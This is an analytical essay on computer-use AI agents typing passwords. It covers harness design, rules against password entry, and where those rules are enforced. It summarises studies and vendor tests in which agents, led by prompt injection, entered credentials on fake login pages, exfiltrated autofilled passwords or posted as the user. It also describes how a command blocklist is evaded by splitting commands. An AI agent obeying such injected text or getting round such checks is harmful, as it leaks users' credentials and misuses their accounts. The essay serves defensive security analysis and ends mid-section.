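# AI agents and password fields: detecting them, refusing to type in them, and signing in by other means

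## How an agent comes to type a password

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. People use these agents for tasks that no simpler connection can handle. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives the examples of third-party dashboards and admin panels, web pages with no public API through which another program could request the data directly. Many of these pages also require a login, so the agent reaches a password field and either types a password or stops.

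Developers disagree about whether an agent should type passwords. Nous Research's *Macos Computer Use*, a set of instructions for an agent that controls a Mac, tells the model never to type passwords or any other secret. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for the Claude models, explains how to give the model a username and password when a task needs them.

### One turn of the agent

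The model takes in text and images and outputs text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, operates the keyboard and mouse. In the cycle that Anthropic describes, the harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model responds with one or more tool calls, which are short structured requests such as a left click at given coordinates. The harness carries these out and sends back the results, usually with a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model responds in plain text with no tool calls. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop and compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

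A tool call contains very little information. In one OpenAI example, the task is to search a page for penguins, and the model replies with a left click at x = 405, y = 157 and a request to type "penguin". The harness turns this into synthetic input, meaning clicks and keystrokes that a program generates. On a Linux desktop, OpenAI's sample code passes the string to xdotool, a utility that simulates a keyboard and mouse; in a browser, it uses Playwright, an automation library. On a Mac, according to *Computer Use*, OpenAI's guide for its Codex app, the user must first grant the Screen Recording permission so that the agent can see and the Accessibility permission so that it can click and type.

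The typing request doesn't specify a field. Anthropic defines its `type` action as entering literal text at the current keyboard focus, which is usually the control last selected by a click or the Tab key. If the click missed the intended field, the text goes somewhere else. The model can also send several actions together (click, type, press Enter, take a screenshot), in which case it gets no screenshot between the click and the Enter. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. A check for password fields would also have to run before each action.

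OpenAI recommends a different arrangement for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a short script and the harness runs it. One script can fill in a whole form. The harness receives a program instead of a list of keystrokes, and OpenAI tells developers to enforce their permission rules inside the functions that the script calls.

Besides pixels, an agent can read the descriptions that applications give the operating system for people who use screen readers, the programs that speak an interface aloud. Myers's introduction explains that the application builds a structured representation of everything it shows, called the accessibility tree, and passes it to the operating system's accessibility interfaces, where the screen reader picks it up. Each control has a role (what kind of thing it is), a name, and a state. Apple's screen reader announces one of Myers's examples as "checked,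 Unsubscribe, checkbox", giving the state, name and role in that order. W3C's *Important Terms* (2014) lists separate interfaces for Windows, the Mac and Linux, and *Accessibility Overview*, from the Chromium project behind the Chrome browser, explains that a browser has to expose web content through all of them. The labels for a secret field therefore differ from platform to platform.

An agent uses the tree as a list of things to act on, and Cloudflare offers developers a service that loads a page and returns its tree for that purpose. The tool that Nous Research documents returns a screenshot with a numbered index. One line of the index gives the role `AXTextField`, the name "Address and Search", and the position and size of the box. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns lines such as `textbox "Search docs"`, each with a reference that the model can use to point to the element without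 estimating coordinates.

That browser tool has two ways to fill a box. `type` sends keystrokes to the current focus, as on the desktop. `form_input` takes an element's reference and sets its value directly, without keystrokes. A developer who wants to keep the agent out of password fields has to cover both, though the second is easier because the request identifies its target. Anthropic's tool for whole desktops uses only screenshots and coordinates. In the browser, the model also relies on screenshots when the tree has no useful entry, which is often the case for remote-desktop windows and interfaces that a page draws as a picture.

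### What a password field does

The dots in a password field hide the password from somebody looking over the user's shoulder. WHATWG's *The input element*, part of the standard that defines HTML, describes the field as a one-line plain text control whose contents the browser should obscure "so that people other than the user cannot see it". MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, adds that the field generally works like any other text box.

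They do that only some of the time. Some browsers let the user switch the dots off, and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's guidelines on digital identity, recommends that sites offer to display the password during entry, because people mistype what they cannot see. The page's own scripts can read the contents whenever they like. MDN demonstrates this with a field that takes a US Social Security number and a script that prints the digits underneath as the user types them. (The same example shows that a row of dots need not mean a password.)

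A password field does not verify who is typing. WHATWG's definition covers how the control displays text and which characters it accepts, and xdotool can fill the box as well as a person can. The field also does not verify who receives the password. Anyone can build a page with a password box and a bank's logo, and what a visitor types there goes to whoever built the page. NIST states that passwords are not phishing-resistant.

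The dots in a password field hide the password from the model's next screenshot, but a model that has just typed the password already had it in plain text.

### Credentials and the signed-in session

A password is one kind of credential, a secret or key that proves identity to a system. NIST treats a PIN as a numeric password. A one-time code comes from an app, a small device or a message, and works once. A recovery code lets people back into an account when they can no longer sign in the usual way. A passkey is a cryptographic key kept on the user's device or in their password manager, which uses it to answer a challenge from the site, so there is nothing to type.

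These differ in how much harm a leak can do. When a site sends a code over a separate channel such as a text message, NIST gives the user ten minutes to complete the login, so a thief who finds the code in a log a week later can't use it. A stolen password works until somebody changes it. NIST tells sites to force a change only when there is evidence of compromise, not periodically, so a password in an old chat transcript can keep working for years if nobody notices the leak.

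According to NIST's *Session Management*, a site issues a session secret after a successful login, and the browser usually keeps it in a cookie. Possession of that secret keeps the user signed in, so the site does not ask for the password at every click. The session ends when the user logs out or when it reaches a limit on total time or on time without activity. Until then, whoever controls the browser can use the account. OpenAI warns Codex users that the agent can interact with pages where they are already signed in, and that sites may treat its clicks as coming from their account. A rule against typing passwords therefore limits how an agent gets into an account but does not restrict what it does once signed in.

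Sessions are also why a login form can appear in the middle of a task. According to NIST, sites ask users to sign in again to confirm that they are still there and haven't walked away from an open browser. If an agent responds with a stored password, it gives the site evidence that the user is present when they may not be.

### An invoice behind a login

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to download September's invoice from the firm's web host. She expects the agent will need to log in, so she includes her username and password in the message. Anthropic's guide similarly advises developers to put both in the prompt, inside labelled tags. But the same guide also lists withholding account login details from the model as a precaution. A developer can't do both, and has to decide whether the task is worth the risk of exposing those details.

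The agent opens the billing page, but the session has expired, so the site shows its login form. The model returns a batch of actions: click the username box, type the name, click the password box, type the password, press Enter, take a screenshot. If the login succeeds, the screenshot shows a list of invoices, and the agent can finish the task in a couple of clicks.

By this point there may be copies of the password in all of these places:

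- The prompt, for as long as the chat application keeps the conversation.
- The model's context, meaning all the text and images that the model reads before each reply. Anthropic's sample loop adds every reply and every result to one growing list and sends the whole list each time, so the password travels again with each later request in the task.
- The tool call. To have the harness type the password, the model writes it out in plain text. Anthropic's sample code for the browser tool then reports back the word "typed" followed by the same string, which makes one more copy in the result.
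- Logs on the developer's side. OpenAI's sample code for running scripts prints each generated script to the console before it asks for approval, and a script that fills in a login form may well contain the password.
- Screenshots. These normally show dots, but they show the password itself if the page has its reveal option on, or if the text went into the username box by mistake. In one of OpenAI's set-ups, screenshots saved on the host machine remain there until somebody removes them.
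- The model provider's servers, which receive the prompt, the context and the images. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from a company that runs browsers for agents, describes OpenAI's interface as keeping the state of the conversation on the server between turns. How long a provider stores any of this depends on the contract and the settings. Anthropic lists its computer use tool as eligible for zero data retention, with some models excepted, and OpenAI applies the user's ChatGPT data controls to what Codex captures.
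- The receiving site. NIST requires sites to store passwords only in a salted and hashed form, from which an attacker cannot easily recover the original, but the page's scripts can read the plain text first. OpenAI accordingly counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, whether or not anyone presses the submit button.

An ordinary login needs only the last of these, plus wherever the owner keeps the password. By the time the typing request reaches the harness, the password is already in the prompt, the context and the tool call, and on the provider's servers. Blocking the request therefore keeps it only from the receiving site and from any screenshot or log that would have followed. Blocking matters most when the password would have gone to the wrong site.

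Prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as instructions, can lead the agent to the wrong site. For example, an attacker might try posting a line on the hosting company's support forum that directs the agent to "verify the account" at another address with a second login form.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. It also warns that working in applications that require a login raises the risk of a bad outcome. Anthropic trains the model to resist such commands and runs classifiers on what the tools return, but it still advises developers to keep sensitive data out of the model's reach.

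At the second login form, the harness receives a request to click at a pair of coordinates and type a string of characters. Nothing in the request identifies the string as a password or the field as one meant for secrets. The harness has to decide whether to allow the typing, and it needs some other way to tell what the field is.

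## What a rule against password entry covers, and who enforces it

"Never let the agent enter a password" sounds like a single rule, but it can mean at least four different ones:

- The password-field rule: the agent doesn't type into a password field, whatever the text is.
- The secrets rule: the agent doesn't type a secret anywhere, whatever kind of box it is.
- The application rule: the agent doesn't operate certain applications at all.
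- The login rule: the agent doesn't complete a login, whether by typing or in some other way.

In the invoice example, an agent that types the owner's password into the billing page breaks the password-field rule, the secrets rule and the login rule at once. No single rule would be enough, because each of the four covers cases that the other three don't.

### A case for each rule

Suppose the agent is already signed in to the billing page, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a support message to change the account's password to one the attacker chose. Suppose also that the site, unlike some, doesn't ask for the old password first. The new password isn't a secret, because the attacker wrote it in the message. The browser is an allowed application, and the agent doesn't log in to anything. Only the password-field rule stops the change, because the box for a new password is normally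 a password field too.

Some products avoid reading password fields, but that alone doesn't prevent an agent from typing in them. According to *Work in desktop apps*, the guide to OpenWork's agent for the Mac, OpenWork leaves standard password fields out of what it reads and masks them in its screenshots, as long as the application marks them correctly. It deals with typing separately, by telling users to enter passwords themselves. The security company Kaspersky reports in *Dear diary* that ChatGPT's Computer History feature, which logs activity on the user's screen, skips masked password fields.

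The secrets rule also covers text boxes that weren't designed for secrets. For example, an agent asking for help on a public forum might paste in an error log that contains an API key, a string that lets a program use somebody's account. No login takes place, but anyone who reads the post can now use the key. Nous Research places a ban of this kind on its agent, Hermes, which covers API keys and credit card numbers as well as passwords. Recognising a secret from the text alone is difficult. Some API keys start with a fixed prefix, but a password can be any string, including an ordinary word. A harness could compare everything the agent types with a list of the user's passwords, but the harness would then have to hold that list.

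The application rule matters most when the agent neither types nor logs in. In an unlocked password manager, clicking a "show" button puts a password on the screen, and it goes to the model in the next screenshot. In a trading app where the user is already signed in, a click or two can sell shares. UiPath, which makes automation software, recommends that users of its Delegate assistant block websites for banking, payments and password managers. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a guide to the part of its desktop app for general office tasks, lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as off limits by default.

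The login rule covers sign-ins that involve no typing. If the browser has already filled in a saved password, the agent only has to click the sign-in button. The same goes for "Sign in with Google" when the user has a Google session open. Nous Research doesn't have this rule. Hermes has a tool that, according to Nous Research, lets the agent fill in saved logins without the secrets entering the conversation.

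OpenAI used to have an even stricter rule. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote machine didn't accept credentials, use autofill or sign in to websites, and a task that needed any of these stopped. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI changed this on August 25. Users can now type their username and password into a separate form, which OpenAI says the model never sees, and the session persists afterwards. The agent still doesn't type the password, but it now works inside a signed-in account. An organisation that relied on the old rule to keep the agent out of its accounts lost that protection.

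### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four rules to seven cases. It assumes that the user allows the browser and other everyday applications.

| Case | Password-field rule | Secrets rule | Application rule | Login rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy password in a developer's own test build | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it if the screen is a login |
| One-time code in a plain text box | Allows it | Stops it | Allows it | Stops it |
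| Answer to a security question | Usually allows it | Stops it if the agent recognises the answer as a secret | Allows it | Stops it during a login |
| Wi-Fi key | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if system settings are off limits | Allows it |
| Password of an encrypted PDF | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it |
| New password at sign-up | Stops it | Unclear | Allows it | Unclear |
| Administrator prompt | Stops typing but not a click | Stops typing but not a click | Stops it if system prompts are off limits | Unclear |

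The password-field rule does the most harm and gives the least protection when an agent is working on a test build. The password is a placeholder such as "test1234" that gives access to nothing of value, and typing it is part of the job. Vendors promote this use. OpenAI lists testing an app that Codex, its coding agent, is building as a good fit for computer use. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's guide for its programming tool Claude Code, gives the example of Claude testing an app's onboarding by clicking through the sign-up screens, which usually include a password box. A developer could make an exception for one named application and one fixed dummy string. An exception for whatever the model judges to be a dummy password would be much less secure, because an attacker can write "test environment" at the top of any login page.

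Many sites take one-time codes in a plain text box, so a check that looks only at the field would let the agent type one. Nous Research lists two-factor challenges (the second step of a login, often a code) separately in its instructions and tells the model to stop and ask when it encounters one.

Whether text is secret can depend on the page where it is typed. "Lisbon" is a destination on a travel site, but on an account-recovery page it may be the answer to a security question about the user's place of birth, and whoever types it may be able to reset the password. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two uses, and a role check won't help if the site uses an ordinary text box.

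A household shares one Wi-Fi key, which admits a device to the network without identifying a person. The password of an encrypted PDF unlocks the file for anyone who has it. Neither is a credential in the usual sense, and neither involves an account, so the login rule doesn't apply. The password-field rule treats them alike, although the need for protection varies. A café may print its Wi-Fi key on the wall, while an employer may have good reason to put a password on a payslip.

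A password that an agent makes up for a sign-up form protects nothing until the site accepts it. After that it is a working password, and it is already in the model's context. A rule about secrets therefore has to specify whether it covers passwords the agent generates. A rule about creating accounts avoids that question. For example, Anthropic says that in the browser built into the Claude Code desktop app, Claude won't create an account without the user's input, even on a site the user has approved.

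An administrator prompt doesn't always ask for a password. On Windows, a user with an administrator account often sees only a Yes button and a No button. A click on Yes can give an installer control of the machine, and no rule about typing covers it. OpenAI words its restriction on Codex more broadly: Codex can't authenticate as an administrator and can't approve security and privacy permission prompts. (Its optional locked use, in which Codex briefly unlocks a locked Mac to carry out a task, is a separate mechanism.)

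Text can also reach a password field without the agent typing it. Codex can interact with the clipboard in the apps it operates, and Claude Code can ask for clipboard access as an extra permission. When an agent pastes, the harness may receive only a keyboard shortcut, not the text. Hermes also has a `set_value` action, which is similar to Anthropic's `form_input` and which Nous Research intends for menus and sliders. A usable rule would therefore be roughly that the harness refuses any action that would put text into a password field, whether by typing, pasting or setting the value, and whatever the text is. One-time codes, security questions and the Yes button need other rules.

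### Training and written instructions

Developers can enforce a rule against password entry through the model's training, its written instructions, the harness, or the operating system. The choice matters most when the model is wrong, for example because it mistakes a password box for a search box or because an attacker has deceived it.

Anthropic relies partly on training. In its Cowork guide, it says it trains Claude to avoid actions such as entering sensitive data, trading stocks and scraping facial images. It warns that these guardrails "aren't absolute" and that users shouldn't rely on them instead of blocking access to sensitive apps. The guide doesn't define sensitive data, so a reader can't tell whether a dummy password or a Wi-Fi key counts.

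Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which covers its browser extension, says that Claude is "prohibited from" inputting sensitive data. It also lists entering sensitive information among the high-risk actions for which Claude asks for confirmation, which suggests that a user can approve it. Perhaps Anthropic means that Claude won't do this unless the user confirms, but it doesn't explain how the two statements fit together. For sign-ins, Anthropic offers an integration with the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login so that Claude never handles the password.

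Training can't prevent Claude from mistaking a password field for a search field, and when that happens, Claude has no reason to apply what it learned about sensitive data. Developers can train against deception, however, by including attacks in the training. Anthropic does this, and reports that attacks now succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of Claude in Chrome. But the tests use techniques that Anthropic already knows to be effective, and an attacker may find new ones. The figure also covers prompt injection in general, with Anthropic's other defences in place, so it doesn't measure how likely Claude, on its own, would be to type a password because a page told it to.

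Nous Research lists its ban under hard rules in a text file of instructions that Hermes loads when it starts to use the computer. The wording is the same in version 1.0.0, a separate file for the Mac, and version 2.1.0, which covers all three desktop systems. Instructions are easy to write and for users to inspect. But Hermes works with any model that can make tool calls, including open models on the user's own machine, and some models follow instructions less reliably than others.

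The model also has to interpret the instructions. One hard rule forbids clicking password prompts, payment screens, two-factor challenges "or anything the user didn't explicitly ask for", which leaves open whether an explicit request lifts the ban. Another makes the user's original prompt "the only source of truth". If the owner in the invoice example gives Hermes her password and asks it to log in, the model has to weigh that request against the rule never to type passwords. It should probably refuse, since that rule has no exceptions, but only the model's judgement ensures that it does. An attacker's text is in the same context as the instructions and can affect that judgement.

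Hermes's tool blocks some actions whatever the model decides. Nous Research lists shortcuts for logging out, locking the screen, emptying the trash and force-deleting files, as well as dangerous shell commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. Under "No keyboard password entry" in its list of limitations, Nous Research mentions only the block on shell commands and advises using the system's autofill for passwords. So it documents a written ban on typing passwords, but no check in the tool that enforces the ban.

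Even the documented block on commands is easy to get around, because it checks each piece of typed text separately against a list of patterns. When it refuses a piece of text, the troubleshooting advice is for the model to break up the command or reconsider.

### The harness

Because the harness carries out every action, a check there can still work when the model has misread the screen or followed an attacker's instructions, provided the check uses information that doesn't come from the model. If the check relies on the same model to identify password fields, it repeats the model's mistake.

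An application's identity is a good source of such information, and most of the harness restrictions that vendors document are application rules. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes how administrators can allow or block individual applications for their employees. They identify a Mac app by its bundle identifier, a name assigned by the developer, and an ordinary Windows program by its verified publisher and product details, because a file name alone isn't enough. If several rules match, the block takes precedence, and an employee can't override it by approving the app. Text on a web page can't change an application's identity or the rules that apply to it.

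Claude Code sorts applications into levels of control. In Anthropic's June 2026 guide, Claude can only look at browsers and trading platforms, can only click in terminals and programming environments, and gets full control of everything else. Users can't change these levels. (The Cowork guide, as noted, describes trading platforms as blocked by default instead.)

As a side effect, these levels restrict where Claude can enter passwords. With view-only access to a browser, Claude can't type into a web login through this tool, and with click-only access to a terminal, it can't answer a password prompt there. Anthropic sends such work to more specialised tools, which have their own safeguards. But a desktop chat program with its own login window falls under "everything else", and Anthropic documents no separate level for the password field in that window. Anthropic also warns that clicking a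 link in an approved email program can open Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome.

OpenAI's guide to Codex bars it from automating terminal apps or Codex itself, because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. The guide doesn't explain how OpenAI enforces these limits or the limit on administrator prompts. Neither the May nor the June 2026 version states a general block on password fields. The guide advises against tasks that require secrets unless the user is present and can approve each step, which implies that some of these tasks can go ahead. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, a later walkthrough for ChatGPT, describes settings for allowed apps and websites but doesn't mention password fields. OpenAI may have an undocumented block, but users have no basis for relying on one.

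A harness can also ask a person for approval instead of refusing. UiPath's *Security overview* distinguishes authorization, in which Delegate asks before it acts, from restriction, which sets limits that no approval can lift. Delegate has three approval modes. The most permissive, Full access, runs ordinary operations without asking, but every mode requires explicit, one-time approval to enter a password. This is the most specific commitment about passwords in any of these vendors' documents. UiPath doesn't explain how Delegate detects that it is about to enter a password, so it's unclear whether Delegate would ask before typing one into a box that doesn't look like a password field.

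An approval step protects against a mistaken or deceived model only if the person reviewing the action notices the problem. When Hermes runs on a schedule with nobody there to answer, it fails closed, meaning it refuses clicks and typing that would need approval. But users can turn approvals off with Hermes's "YOLO" mode, in which only a short list of absolute blocks still applies, according to Nous Research.

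The harness can also have a second model review each action. In the browser built into Claude Code, Anthropic's safety classifiers check Claude's clicks and typing on external pages, and the user has to approve any action they flag. A separate classifier may not make the same mistake as the agent, so an attacker may have to fool both, but the classifier can still be wrong. For its most restricted mode, Nous Research requires a person to review a list of permitted apps and tools in advance, and doesn't accept a language model's judgement as a substitute.

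Hermes passes its actions to a driver from another developer, Cua. Cua's *Set permissions* says the driver checks every call outside the model before it reaches the desktop, and the agent can't change the check's settings with a tool call. By default, the driver allows typing without asking, but administrators can limit which apps it operates and what text it types. Cua's example policy accepts up to 500 printable characters, which would let through nearly any password. The rules apply to the tool's name and the call's arguments, and Cua lists no rule based on whether the target is a password field.

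The agent must also be unable to change or disable any check in the harness. An agent that can click through a settings window might switch off its own restrictions, which is one reason to keep the agent out of the app that runs it, as OpenAI and OpenWork do. UiPath stores Delegate's permissions in an encrypted file that users can change only through the settings screen, so that a compromised agent can't edit the file directly.

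### The operating system

The operating system can block an action even if the harness has allowed it. macOS does this until the user grants the Accessibility permission, and OpenWork notes that it can't grant itself that permission. The permission is broad, so once the user grants it, the harness has to determine which applications the agent may operate.

Windows has a boundary that applies more directly to administrator prompts. It gives each program an integrity level, and a program at the normal level can't fully control one that runs with administrator rights. According to Nous Research, an agent at the normal level can't read the accessibility tree of an administrator window or click in it. The screenshot looks normal and the agent gets a success result for the click, but nothing happens. UiPath describes the same limit for Delegate and recommends that regulated organisations run Delegate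 without administrator rights to keep the limit in place.

Windows enforces this boundary regardless of whether the model has understood the screen or what an attacker has told it. But Nous Research warns that some keystrokes get through, so Tab and Enter can still move around an administrator dialog. An agent that the user starts with administrator rights can also operate those windows like any others. The boundary doesn't protect web logins, because a browser normally runs at the same level as the agent, so Windows doesn't stop the agent from typing into the password field on the billing page.

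## The argument for refusing, premise by premise

A refusal at the billing page would therefore have to come from the harness, and it would also block logins that the owner wants. The argument for refusing anyway has four premises:

1. An attacker can lead an agent to enter credentials on the wrong page.
2. A secret that passes through the model can leak or resurface later.
3. The harm outlasts the task.
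4. A refusal at the password field prevents enough of this harm to justify its cost.

There is good evidence that agents fall for fake login pages. It's much harder to show that refusing to type in password fields prevents enough harm, because in several well-documented attacks the agent never typed in one.

### Leading an agent to the wrong page

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a web page could get an agent to log in when its task didn't require it. The researchers copied 80 real pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites, and added a popup to each that presented logging in as a necessary step. The agent could close the popup or click a login button that led to a form the researchers controlled. Each agent's background information included made-up personal data that it could enter in the form. The 1,175 tasks, such as finding or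 comparing information, came from Mind2Web, an existing collection of realistic web tasks. The researchers wrote the popups without using the task, the model or the agent's instructions, since a real attacker wouldn't know them.

Guo and colleagues ran Browser-Use, an open-source program for operating a browser, with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked the fake login button in 93% of runs and went on to enter sensitive data in 86%. Each page had three tasks, each attempted three times, and the attack worked at least once on every page against every model. It also worked on other agent programs. When they ran Browser-Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern with GPT-4o, the agents entered sensitive data in 68% to 89% of runs, depending on the program, with an average of 79%.

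The models differed mainly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually completed the form. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it half-finished, stopped early or went back to the original task. The researchers suggest that being good at completing tasks can make an agent more vulnerable, because it treats the fake login as one more step. But newer models may also be better at spotting fakes, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

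Guo and colleagues also tried defences in the user's task instructions, in the agent's standing instructions and in a layer that supervises its actions. These reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

The 86% is the share of runs in which the agent entered sensitive information of any kind, not just passwords. Some of that information might have gone into ordinary text boxes, where a password-field rule wouldn't apply. The experiment does show that agents often treat a login as part of the job when it isn't.

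One objection is that current models can recognise phishing, which means using fake messages and pages to trick people into giving up their credentials. Every frontier model (the most capable models of the day) can do this when asked, according to Jason Meller of the password manager 1Password in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*. But an agent working through an inbox is trying to get the work done, and that is a different task from identifying phishing.

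1Password (2026) built a benchmark called SCAM to test models in that situation. The agent gets a routine office task, such as checking email or filling in a login, with a threat hidden in its surroundings and no real accounts or credentials involved. 1Password reports that safety scores ranged from 35% to 92% and that every model made at least one critical error, which in real life would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the worst model averaged 20 of these errors per run across 30 scenarios. In one case 1Password describes, one of the most capable models opened a phishing link, took the password from the vault and typed it into the fake login page within ten seconds of being asked to check the inbox.

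SCAM also provides the best evidence against building a check into the harness. When 1Password gave the models a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats, critical errors fell from 65 to 2. Perhaps, then, developers should write better instructions and let the agent log in. But 1Password ran the test, wrote both the scenarios and the document, and has a commercial interest in the result because it wants agents to get their credentials from its vault. Attackers who know what the advice says can also work around it, and Guo and colleagues found that instructions alone left some leaks. Even so, the drop is large enough that developers should probably add instructions like these whatever else the harness does.

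The other vendor tests come from Guardio, which sells protection against scams. In its *Scamlexity* (2025), researchers used a new ProtonMail address to send an email that claimed to come from the bank Wells Fargo and linked to a real phishing page that had been active for several days. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, marked the email as a to-do item, opened the link without checking it, asked the user to enter their credentials and helped to fill in the form. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet entered the username and password itself, but Guardio doesn't claim this.

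In another test, the researchers made a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. In others, it filled in the saved address and credit card and placed the order. Guardio doesn't report how often each happened, so we know from these tests that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. In 2026, Guardio got Comet to fall for a phishing scam in under four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

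### Secrets that leak or resurface

The login at the billing page left copies of the owner's password in several places. The risk depends on whether an attacker can get at those copies.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) set up a travel website where visitors could leave comments. They posted comments containing malicious instructions for agents, then asked four agents to do harmless tasks such as summarising the page. One agent, Do Browser, runs as an extension inside the user's own browser. A comment directed it to Facebook's login form, where the browser had automatically filled in the login for a test account. Do Browser made the hidden password readable and sent the login to a server the researchers controlled.

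This demonstration did not measure how often the attack works. The 80% to 100% success rates that Shapira and colleagues report come from repeated trials of other attacks, such as copying local files and posting on social media. They ran those trials on Browser Use, which starts a fresh browser without the user's saved logins. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by now.

Do Browser didn't have to type the password to leak it, since the browser had already put it on the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, found that other products can read such passwords too. They typed text into password fields and asked seven AI browsers and extensions what it was. ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome both read it out, although the screen showed only dots. According to Claude's output, it had read the page's underlying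 structure. Such accounts aren't always reliable, but it's hard to see how else it could have obtained the text. So the dots hide a password in screenshots but not from an agent that reads the page in other ways.

An agent can also bring up a secret in a later conversation. In the same study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had the agents visit test pages about a person called Alice and the animals she likes. Near the end, they asked Comet for all of Alice's animals, and it listed seven, citing past conversations and pages. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also used earlier chats when working in other tabs. The study didn't test this with passwords, and a model might decline to repeat one. But a password in a saved chat could be available to the agent when it visits another site, including an attacker's.

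Refusing to type a password into a field doesn't remove copies of it that already exist. In the SCAM case, the agent took the password from the vault before it typed anything, so a refusal would have kept the password from the attacker but not from the model. Refusing may still help indirectly, because an owner who knows that her agent never types passwords has no reason to put one in the prompt, and a developer has no reason to let the agent read them from the vault. That benefit depends on people knowing about the rule, so an unannounced check would provide little of it.

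Ordinary software also leaks passwords. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which browsers' autofill exposed passwords without any action by the user, and in which malicious scripts and extensions read passwords from the page. It would therefore be unfair to compare an agent with a perfectly safe way of signing in. But an agent creates more copies of the password, and the agent reading it sometimes follows instructions in strangers' comments.

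### How long the harm lasts

A password the agent gives away keeps working until somebody changes it, even if the agent finishes its task in two minutes. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that phishing sites can pass stolen logins on to others, so the owner may have to deal with several thieves. If she uses the same password elsewhere, her other accounts are at risk too.

She can fix this by changing her password if she knows about the theft. But if she was using an agent, she may not have seen the page. Guardio makes a similar point about its bank test, in which the user never saw the suspicious sender's address because Comet handled everything from the email to the login page.

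A second factor, such as a one-time code, limits what a thief can do with the password alone. It helps less if the fake page also asks for the code and the agent can read the owner's messages, since an agent that logs in as part of its task may enter the code too. Many accounts also have no second factor. I expect passwords to become less valuable to thieves as more sites adopt passkeys, but most passwords an agent can type today are still enough to sign in.

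### What an agent can do when it's already signed in

The hardest objection to answer is that a signed-in agent can do plenty of harm without a password. Many products put the agent in this position. Comet, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension all work inside the user's signed-in sessions, according to the newsletter aicentral. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent as one that acts with the user's full privileges and doesn't have to authenticate again between tasks.

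Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one site from reading or changing a page on another. For example, a malicious page can't read the user's balance from a bank page open in another tab. But an agent that can read both pages can pass information from one to the other.

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how well this separation works in seven products: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Comet. Once the user had given any permission required, all seven could access web pages as the signed-in user sees them. Four (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could also read content embedded in a page from another site.

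The researchers carried out the full theft against Atlas, whose agent copied content from another site embedded in their page and submitted it to them. The attack also worked in the other direction, so an embedded advertisement could steal from the page around it. The other three products met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers tried only simple prompt injections on them, which failed. If an injection succeeded, an attacker could also make the agent submit forms on other sites.

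Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings, but OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full prompt injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid these browsers for now. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar successful attacks on several products.

An agent can also act as the user. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, Do Browser followed instructions on a web page and posted a confession of theft on a test Twitter account. The agent was already signed in, so a rule against typing in password fields would not have prevented the post.

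One reply is that a session gives an attacker much less than a password does. To misuse a session through the agent, the attacker has to keep control of the agent, and can act only while it is running and the session lasts. The site may also ask for a fresh login before a sensitive change, such as a new email address, and the owner can end the session by signing out. An attacker who has the password no longer needs the agent. He can sign in from his own computer next month, answer the site's request for a fresh login, try the password on other sites and sell it.

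This reply works for an account like the one at the web host, where the agent's session gives access to some invoices and perhaps some settings. It works less well for an email account. Shapira and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a signed-in session to start a password reset or redirect recovery information, and so take over the account. The reply fails almost completely for a password manager, where one session can give access to every password in the vault. CyberScoop reports that the security company Zenity found an attacker could have Comet take over a password manager where the user was signed in, change passwords and extract secrets, while the user saw nothing unusual. Perplexity issued a fix in February 2026.

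Some harm done during a session is also permanent. A payment may be impossible to reverse, and the owner cannot get a stolen document back by signing out.

The value of refusing to type passwords depends on what the agent can already reach. If it starts in an empty browser, the refusal keeps it out of every account that needs a typed password. If it runs in the owner's everyday browser, with her email and password manager open, the refusal protects relatively little, and closing those two sessions first would protect more.

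### Whether a refusal at the field prevents enough

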